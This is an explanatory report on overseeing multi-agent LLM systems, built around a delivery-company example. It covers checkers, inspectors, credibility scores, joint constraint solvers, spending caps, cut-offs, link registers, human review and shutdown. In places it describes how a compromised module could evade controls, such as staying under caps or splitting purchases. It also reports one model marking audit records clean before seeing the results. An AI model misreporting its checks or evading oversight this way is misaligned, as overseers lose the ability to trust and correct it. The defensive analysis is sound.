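An independent check compares a result with evidence before anyone acts on it. In the repaired incident review, the agent that writes the report must name a cause and cite the records that support it. A separate checker then checks whether the events happened in the right order, whether the proposed cause could produce the fault, whether undoing the change fixed it, and whether another cause fits better. The checker can't see who made the original claim, so a vice-president's rank can't influence it. The writer can use each approval only once, for a single entry.

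An earlier version of this check blocked reports that had good evidence, which accounts for many of the operational failures the audits found. With the final version, the writer completed all 20 reports, and none blamed the vendor. However, GPT-5.6 Terra had also never blamed the vendor in 12 runs without the check, so the absence of blame may be due as much to the model as to the repaired check.

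The contract repair was tested only on contracts with a serious defect, and the workflow correctly escalated all 20 instead of signing them. A rule that escalated every contract would have scored just as well. The test therefore doesn't show how many good contracts the check would delay, which is its main potential drawback.

The delivery company could check the forecast against orders. If customers have placed 1,000 orders for the eastern district by Wednesday evening and the roster covers 600, software can hold the roster until somebody resolves the difference. Because the orders come from another system, an outsider who controls only A can't defeat this check unless A can write to the order database. The check delays the roster, since the company must wait until enough orders have arrived.

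### Challengers and inspectors

Huang and colleagues tested two ways for language-model agents to catch one another's mistakes. The "challenger" method instructs every agent, through its profile, to question the work it receives. The "inspector" method adds an agent that intercepts each message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that one linear team (an analyst, a coder and a tester) solved with and without these methods.

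| Team | No bad agent | Coder with altered instructions | Errors inserted into coder's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| With challengers | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| With an inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| With both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The altered instructions lowered the original team's score by 32.9 points, and the two methods together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. For inserted errors, they recovered 93% of the loss. These are large effects for simple changes, which lowered accuracy little or not at all when every agent was sound. The inspector requires at least one more model call for every message it reads.

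The 96.4% figure is the best result for one team on one kind of task, and it comes from older models. Programming also suits inspection because the problem statement contains what an inspector needs to judge the code. But an inspector reading A's forecast of 600 parcels would have no reason to object unless it could also see the orders.

In these tests the coder was bad and the inspector was sound. A compromised inspector could rewrite every message in the team. Even if it did no more harm than a bad coder, it would lose the team about 33 points, while a sound inspector recovers about 31 points when the coder is bad. On those figures, an inspector is worth adding only if it is less likely to go wrong than the coder. It may not be less likely if both use the same model and read the same text. Giving the inspector no tools and no outside text except the messages would reduce what an attacker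 could do with it.

### Credibility scores

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, let a team learn which members to rely on. Every agent starts with a score of, for example, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each question, the system rewards or penalises the team according to the quality of its answer and updates each agent's score:

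new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r),

where r is the team's reward, between −1 and 1, c is the agent's contribution to the answer, and η sets how quickly scores change. The contribution can be a Shapley value if the agents answer separately. When they communicate, calculating that value would mean running every possible smaller team again, so a language model acts as judge and estimates it. The system then gives more weight to answers from agents with higher scores.

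In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to mislead the team. On school mathematics problems, scores raised one team of small models from 23% to about 42% accuracy, and another from 65% to 75.5%. The paper summarises the gains as 6 to 30 percentage points, but its results range from a 7-point loss to a 51-point gain, both on open-ended research questions. With one to four bad agents out of five, accuracy on a mathematics and statistics test stayed near 31% with scores and never exceeded 24% with unweighted coordination.

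Majority voting outperformed the scores on the school mathematics problems, possibly because the judge misjudged each agent's contribution. On 50 programming problems, a single sound agent solved 32% before communicating with the others, while the scored teams solved 12% or 16% after communicating.

The judge is the weakest point. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o mini judge with a much smaller model, the best team's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. An attacker who controlled the judge could give the bad agents the highest scores. The design also assumes that the agent combining the answers is trustworthy. The judge needs two extra model calls per round, and Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a judge good enough to make the system work might do better to give that model the task.

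A patient attacker could also exploit the scores. If each good week multiplies a forecaster's score by 1.02, the score rises from 0.5 to 1 in 35 weeks, and one bad week of equal weight lowers it only to 0.98. A forecaster compromised by an outsider just before Christmas would enter the most expensive week of the year with almost full credibility. The method also needs several agents answering the same question, but the delivery company has only one forecaster.

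### Joint constraints on every module's actions

A ledger enforces one limit. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, propose a program, CAMCO, that checks all modules' proposed actions together before any of them takes effect. If agent i proposes action aᵢ, the program looks for the set of actions that maximises

Σ Uᵢ(aᵢ), subject to Φ(a₁, …, aₙ) = 1 and Σ Rᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ τ.

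Uᵢ is the action's value and Rᵢ is its risk. Φ equals 1 only if the whole set satisfies every policy, such as a rule that the agent requesting a payment can't also approve it. τ is the limit on total risk. Each agent must also have the permissions and resources for its action.

The modules negotiate a joint plan. Each proposes the action with the highest value of Uᵢ − λRᵢ, where λ is the weight on risk. The program replaces any proposal that breaks a rule with the nearest allowed one. If the total risk is still too high, the program raises λ and the modules propose again. If they haven't agreed after a set number of rounds, the program uses a safe plan.

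Suppose S can choose a plan worth 10 with a risk of 6 or one worth 8 with a risk of 2, while R can choose a plan worth 12 with a risk of 5 or one worth 7 with a risk of 1. The limit on total risk is 8. With λ at 0, both choose the more valuable plan and the total risk is 11. When λ reaches 0.6, S's plans are worth 6.4 and 6.8 after the charge for risk, so S switches to the safer plan while R keeps its original one, and the total risk drops to 7. The company keeps 20 of the original 22 in value, because S loses only 2 by switching, whereas R would have lost 5.

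Pasupuleti and colleagues simulated payment approvals, payroll changes and software releases, with 500 runs of each. The table gives the range across the three.

| Method | Joint actions that broke a policy | Value kept | Runs without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 18.6–31.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules that reject bad proposals | 0% | 65.8–74.6% | 8.4–18.6% |
| Each agent limits its own risk | 3.8–9.4% | 89.3–93.4% | 2.6–5.8% |
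| CAMCO | 0% | 92.1–96.8% | 0.8–2.0% |

CAMCO needed between 2.1 and 2.8 rounds on average. Agents that limited their own risk separately still let some violations through, which supports enforcing shared rules jointly. Tighter risk limits reduced the value CAMCO kept, to 78% at the tightest setting.

There were no violations because the program is designed to accept only plans that satisfy every rule it has been given. The simulations can't show whether a company has written the right rules or estimated risks correctly. The safe plan can also fail, because CAMCO returns to the modules' last compliant settings, and yesterday's roster may break today's rules if two drivers are ill.

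The simulations contained no compromised module or compromised checker. If an outsider made S ignore λ and keep proposing its riskier plan, λ would rise until R gave way at 1.25. R would lose 5 in value, whereas a sound S would have lost 2. A compromised module can therefore push losses onto others without breaking any rule. False data would also pass, because a roster based on a false count of 600 parcels can comply with every policy. An attacker who controlled CAMCO itself could approve any plan, so CAMCO needs stricter protection than the modules it checks.

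### Different underlying models

Using different models for different modules could prevent one hidden instruction or shared blind spot from affecting all of them. This protection is only partial because when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. A company can't pick a single safest model and use it everywhere, since the rankings of the ten models that Ma and colleagues tested in each workflow had an average correlation of only 0.36 between workflows. For example, Llama 3.3 70B disclosed restricted information in one of nine runs but sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 21 of 24.

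This suggests matching models to jobs, including the job of checking. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 100 records to audit, 44 of which contained a known failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged all 44 and Kimi K2.6 flagged 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. According to its logs, Grok issued commands to inspect the records, then marked them clean before the results came back. A company that chose Grok as a second checker because it came from another vendor would have gained very little.

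A mix of models also costs more to maintain, because engineers must write and test instructions for each one. The expense is most worthwhile where a checker would otherwise run on the same model as the module it checks.

### When a cap pays for itself

A cap limits how much a module can spend or change in a given time, and it works even if nobody recognises the attack. If R can hire at most five vans a day at $300 each, an outsider who controls R can waste no more than $1,500 a day on them. The total loss depends on how many days pass before the company notices.

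Caps can also limit the influence of data. Suppose a forecast can't cut a district's drivers and vans to more than 10% below the monthly average. If the eastern district normally needs ten drivers for 1,000 parcels, a false forecast of 600 would leave it with nine drivers instead of six, and 100 parcels would remain at the depot instead of 400. The cap would cost money on quiet days. If there really were only 600 parcels, the company would pay nine drivers when six would be enough.

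Assume that such a cap costs the company $4,000 a week on average. Assume also that it turns a compromised week from a loss of $40,000 into a saving of $10,000, before that cost. If p is the weekly chance that A is compromised, the expected values in thousands of dollars are

without the cap: 60(1 − p) − 40p = 60 − 100p
with the cap: 60(1 − p) + 10p − 4 = 56 − 50p.

The cap saves more than it costs when 50p exceeds 4, so the chance of compromise, p, must be above 8%. At 5% the company would be $1,500 a week worse off with the cap, and at 10% it would be $1,000 a week better off. S and R do better without A when the chance of compromise is above a certain threshold, which the cap raises from 30% to 52%.

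Faster detection reduces the need for a cap. With an average of 50 sound weeks between compromises, as before, p reaches the 8% threshold when each compromise lasts about 4.3 weeks. On these figures, a company that reliably found and removed the intruder within a month would save money by leaving the forecast uncapped. A larger possible loss increases the need for a cap. If an uncapped compromise cost $100,000 a week and the cap still turned that loss into a saving of $10,000, the threshold would fall to 3.6%.

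An attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it, for example by lowering every forecast by 9%. Several capped modules can also do more damage together than one could alone, so the shared ledger should cap total spending.

### Cutting off a module

An automatic cut-off disconnects a module when software detects a warning sign, such as forecasts that differ from the depots' own parcel counts by more than 30% for two days. If the cut-off acts at the start of a compromised week and S and R then plan without a forecast, the company saves $30,000 that week instead of losing $40,000, so the cut-off is worth $70,000. A false alarm costs $30,000, because the company gives up a sound forecast.

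If A is compromised in 10% of weeks and the software catches 90% of those, the cut-off prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $70,000 = $6,300 a week. It then saves more than it costs as long as false alarms occur in fewer than about 23% of the weeks when A is not compromised. If A is compromised in only 1% of weeks, that limit falls to about 2%. An attacker might also falsify the depot counts so that the software disconnects a forecaster that is working properly.

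These figures assume that S and R can work without A. If engineers have deleted the monthly averages and S can't produce a roster without a forecast, savings in a cut-off week might fall to zero. The acceptable rate of false alarms would then drop from 23% to about 7%, and staff may hesitate to use the cut-off. The company can test the fallback by disconnecting A for a day. The test would cost about $4,300 (a seventh of the weekly difference) and would let the company find missing data or permissions before an attack.

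A company that already has the cap gains less from the cut-off, because the cap turns a $40,000 loss in a compromised week into a $10,000 saving. Catching the compromise then adds only $20,000, and false alarms must again stay below about 7%. The benefits of the two controls overlap, but the company pays the full cost of each.

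## Who should approve, watch and stop a coalition?

Caps, ledgers and cut-offs need people to set them, watch for warning signs and act. Suppose the delivery company approves its modules one at a time. The overtime manager approves S, the fleet manager approves R and the IT department approves A. Nobody approves the coalition as a whole, so nobody decides whether R should carry out hire requests from S, or whether the grocery department can spare the vans that the joint plan needs.

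Testing the modules separately leaves the same gap. S may build good rosters and R may hire vans correctly when it receives a valid request, so both pass. The risk that S will spend money without permission arises only once the company connects them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that individually safe agents may not be safe together.

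In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution means working out which agents and people caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from a responsible person or organisation. Oversight lets people follow what agents do and intervene, and evaluation checks whether the system is fit for purpose. The report describes several controls for each practice but prescribes none, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost.

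### Failures between two departments

Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable person or body answerable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Naming someone answerable is enough when a failure has one source. Attribution can fail because the records are incomplete, because they are complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or because no step was decisive. Better records help only with the first two problems. The service agents that together exceeded the $40 cap come close to the third, because each agent's payments were within its own limit.

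Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility for such cases to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. Choosing the right role is difficult. In the earlier example, a parcel plan saved S and R $20,000 a week and cost the grocery and customer-service departments $30,000. The overtime and fleet managers would both have approved it, but an owner with authority over all four departments would have had a reason to refuse. A coalition's owner therefore needs authority over every department the coalition can harm, including those with no module in it.

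In a large company, that person may be too senior to follow the details. Reid and colleagues point out that a division or even a team can count as an "organisation" if it governs its own agents. Two departments with separate budgets, logs and administrators may then need some of the arrangements that partner firms use, such as a joint log, joint tests and an agreed incident response.

They may also need shared definitions. One department could use a "deadline" field for the time a parcel leaves the depot, while another uses it for the time the parcel reaches the customer. Both departments' modules would accept the completed form but act on it differently. Reid and colleagues add that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes such differences in its classification of agent risks because an attacker could exploit them.

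### A register of modules and links

The company can't approve a coalition it doesn't know about. A register should therefore list the links between modules as well as the modules. Part of the delivery company's register might look like this.

| Link | What passes through it | What the receiving side can do | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to S | Parcel forecast | Change drivers' shifts | Operations director |
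| A to R | Parcel forecast | Move vans between depots | Operations director |
| S to R | Requests for vans | Hire vans at $300 each | Operations director |
| S and R | Table of depot opening hours | Change rosters and van plans | Depot managers |
| R and the grocery module | No messages, but the same vans | Leave a grocery round without a van | Operations director |

The last row is the easiest to forget because the two modules never communicate.

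Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner. If three copies of S share one login, the log can show that S requested a van but not which copy did. They also recommend mapping how information flows between agents. Comparing this map with the register would reveal links that nobody has approved. It might not reveal that R has come to park spare vans wherever S tends to leave drivers free, because this unplanned arrangement develops through shared capacity. To find it, somebody would have to notice that each module's plans had begun to follow the other's.

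Before approving a link, the owner should know how much the receiving module could lose by acting on a false message, which departments outside the coalition would be harmed, and whether the modules can work without the link. The approval should also have an end date. According to the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is in effect a different agent, so a change to S should reopen the approvals for its links even before they expire.

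Ten modules that all communicate directly have 45 links, so a two-day review of each link would take 90 working days. The company could use a standard approval for links that carry only a number and can't trigger spending, and reserve the full review for links that carry free text or requests for action. New uses of pooled vans or budgets would also need a full review, even if the modules exchange no new messages.

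Some reviewers may refuse to approve anything. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent systems never get beyond experiments because conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system might do, and a general-purpose agent has no such list. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's powers enough to make a list possible, which also rules out some useful work. Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives. People could approve an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, or give the agent more freedom as it builds up a good record, as they would with an apprentice. The comparison is imperfect because a company can't hold an AI system answerable for its actions.

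### Separate duties and shared targets

Companies already stop one employee from both requesting and approving a large payment. The same rule can apply to modules, so that R can request extra vans but a separate program or person approves the hire. It should also apply to the managers who approve links. If a link between S and R would improve the overtime figures, the overtime manager should not decide on it alone.

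Separation of duties may work less well with agents than with people, because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter agents. The owner should therefore also check whether the requesting and approving modules approve each other's requests.

An approval can also go out of date while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that allows a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to the $10,000 it intended. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. They recommend checking authority at every privileged action and narrowing it at each handoff. If R asks another agent to hire two vans for Thursday, that agent should receive permission to hire those two vans, not R's full hiring powers.

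Targets should reflect shared limits too. In the payments experiment, some agents could meet a target more easily by paying customers. Suppose such an agent earns 20 points for paying $15 to a customer who is already at the cap. If the company deducts two points for every dollar above the cap, the agent ends up 10 points worse off. Applying the deduction to every service agent would give each of them a reason to check what the others had paid. The deduction affects only modules that learn from their scores or choose actions to improve them, so the company still needs the ledger.

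Rewarding agents for looking safe is risky. Reid and colleagues advise companies to keep safety monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of any training signal. Otherwise, training may favour messages that mislead the monitor. A deduction based on the ledger's total is less prone to this problem because it depends on the money paid, not on how an agent describes the payment.

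### From simulation to full release

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends testing a group of agents in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences. The table applies these stages to a new link between S and R.

| Stage | Test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The modules plan invented weeks, including ones with broken vans or a late forecast | Habits that take months to develop |
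| Sandbox | The modules use realistic copies of company systems but can't move real vans | Unusual events missing from the copies |
| Pilot | The link operates at one depot, with extra staff and strict limits | Problems that staff correct without recording them |
| Full release | The link operates everywhere, and staff monitor it | Failures that nobody thought to look for |

Results that conflict with an earlier stage are a reason to stop and investigate. The pilot needs particular care because it usually has more human supervision than the finished system will have. If a depot supervisor phones a driver whenever a van is missing, the pilot may look successful even though the handoff between S and R is unreliable. The company should reduce supervision to its intended level before the pilot ends, and count every correction as a failure.

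Simulated failure rates also need adjusting. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed rate p by a safety factor n, which should be larger when the simulation is less likely to match reality. Suppose a new link saves $1,000 a week, each failure costs $30,000, and the link fails in 2% of simulated weeks. The expected loss is $600 a week, so the link seems worthwhile. With a safety factor of three, the estimated failure rate rises to 6% and the expected loss to $1,800 a week, which is more than the link saves. Any factor above about 1.7 reverses the decision. Their report has no formula for choosing the factor, so it remains a judgement, which the method makes visible but not more accurate.

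Repeatedly simulating ordinary weeks is a poor way to find rare failures. Even after 100 simulated weeks without a failure, the true weekly failure rate could still be nearly 4%. The 2025 report therefore recommends causing faults deliberately. In its example of a manufacturer's supply chain, a forecasting agent misreads a figure of "105K units", and agents for purchasing, production and transport act on the error. Testers insert the mistake in a sandbox and add up the resulting spending on materials, overtime and transport. This lets them calculate the cost of one wrong entry, which they could not do by testing the forecasting agent alone.

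The testers should not be under pressure to release the system. Reid and colleagues recommend that the people who try to break it either work independently of the developers or have incentives to find faults. In the delivery company, neither the overtime manager nor A's vendor should be in charge of these tests.

Staged testing also has limits. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a wide gap between existing tests and real deployments. The number of possible situations grows rapidly as a company adds agents, the agents adapt to one another, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Reid and colleagues conclude that testing groups of agents still needs new methods and standards.

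### Human review that cannot keep up

When a person must approve every important action, modules can produce requests faster than people can assess them. Drawing on older research about automation, Reid and colleagues write that people begin to trust the system's output too readily (automation bias), and that repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. This can continue unnoticed because a tired reviewer's approval looks the same in the records as a careful reviewer's.

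The main recommendation is to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. The company would track how long requests wait, how long the reviewer spends on each one and how often the reviewer rejects or escalates one. When the workload exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the modules down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing the modules down reduces the coalition's gain, and the company should count that loss when it decides whether the coalition is worthwhile.

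The company can measure how well requests are reviewed by inserting known errors among the real ones. Suppose the modules send 400 requests a day, four of which contain a serious error, and one person reviews all 400 in six hours, or 54 seconds each. A reviewer who catches 55% of the inserted errors at that speed would catch an average of 2.2 of the four real ones.

Suppose software sends the reviewer only the 100 riskiest requests. The reviewer has 3.6 minutes for each and catches 90% of inserted errors. If three of the four real errors are among those 100, the reviewer catches an average of 2.7, despite seeing a quarter as many requests. Reviewing only the selected requests catches more errors on average than reviewing everything if the selection includes more than 61% of the errors (55/90).

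Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects. Amit Verma, a technology executive quoted by Das and Aryan, proposes a similar division but would also bar models from some actions entirely. A compromised module could avoid human review by splitting a large purchase into many small ones, so the rule should depend on the total in the shared ledger as well as the size of each request.

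Reviewers may also approve a request because they can't tell how it arose. The log for R might show a reasonable request from S, while the false forecast behind it appears only in the log for A. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise all the agents' logs together. They suggest testing these tools by asking reviewers to reconstruct, for a sample of completed jobs, what happened and where someone could have intervened. They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, which keeps their skills in use.

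### Disconnecting a module and recovering

A reviewer who can approve requests but can't stop a module has little control over it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools, undo pending actions and switch to manual work. For each module, the delivery company should name a person who can take these steps without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

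That person will have to act before knowing the cause. On the earlier figures, S and R do better without A once the chance that it is compromised exceeds 30%. If A is disconnected at that threshold, it will turn out to be uncompromised in seven cases out of ten. A company that criticises staff for every unnecessary disconnection will teach them to wait too long.

Stopping one module may not stop the work it started, because agents launched by an orchestrator can keep running after it shuts down. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every agent the orchestrator launched and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Das and Aryan that a kill switch should be the last line of defence, after narrow permissions and limits on the damage any single agent can do.

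Recovery depends on the logs. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, the messages it exchanged, its intermediate results and how it interpreted what it received. In the example of the false forecast, the record should show that S rostered six drivers because it used A's figure of 600 parcels. Engineers could then find every roster and van plan based on that figure without having to check each one by hand.

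The company can rehearse this by inserting a false forecast into a test system and giving a manager only the final roster and van plan. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose measuring the "time to discovery", how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the original error. If that takes two days and the manager cannot justify disconnecting A sooner, a real compromise would cost $20,000, or two-sevenths of the weekly $70,000 calculated earlier. The rehearsal should also cover returning A to service, including who decides that it is safe to reconnect. Because several departments must act together, they should agree on the plan before an incident.

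### Voluntary guidance and binding law

Most official guidance on these duties is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a framework specifically for AI agents. It warns that responsibility is harder to assign when agents don't follow a fixed workflow and several parties are involved, and advises organisations to define each party's duties clearly. It also recommends limiting agents' access to tools and outside systems, and using identity management and access controls to make their actions traceable.

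Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Its advice on human control includes approval at significant checkpoints, audits of whether those approvals are effective and automated monitoring, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies and automation bias. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

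In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) describes an August 2025 plan to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. In February 2026, NIST launched a separate initiative on standards for agents. Vaughan's *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that by June NIST had finished its listening sessions and drafts of the adapted controls were appearing. In another project, NIST is examining how companies can verify an agent's identity and define its permissions.

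Vaughan, writing on a personal blog, expects the initiative to shape companies' compliance obligations from late 2026. The law firm Pillsbury is more cautious, saying that NIST's work is not binding but often influences what regulators expect and buyers require. A contract could therefore require a company to follow a NIST standard even though no law does.

The European Union's AI Act creates binding duties that could apply to a module like S. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or if it monitors and evaluates their performance. S would probably qualify if it gave the best routes to drivers with the fastest past deliveries, but it might not if it considered only availability and wages. An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.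 It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and inform affected workers before using the system.

Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to employment and the later one to AI in regulated products. The duties apply to an AI system, so a company would also have to establish whether S is a system by itself or part of a larger one that includes A and R.

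### What firms report

Das and Aryan report that, in the Infosys and HfS Research survey cited earlier, only 16% of the 500 enterprises considered their cybersecurity ready to handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The share that had deployed agents across the whole enterprise was also 16%. The survey report attributes this caution partly to a lack of governance and accountability.

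Infosys sells IT services, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies are unprepared. The published figures describe confidence and deployment, but do not show how many firms approve links between modules, name someone who can disconnect them or rehearse recovery. A company may feel ready without keeping a register of links, or feel unready because it has tested its controls and found faults.

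They also do not show whether firms with such practices have fewer incidents. Reid and colleagues base their recommendations on known ways that agents fail and on long experience of managing people, not on a comparison of incident rates between organisations. The case for a shutdown plan or a named owner is strong even without that comparison, because both cost little and the company will need them in any serious incident. The case for reviewing every link is weaker, because the reviews take staff time and nobody in these sources has measured how many failures they prevent.
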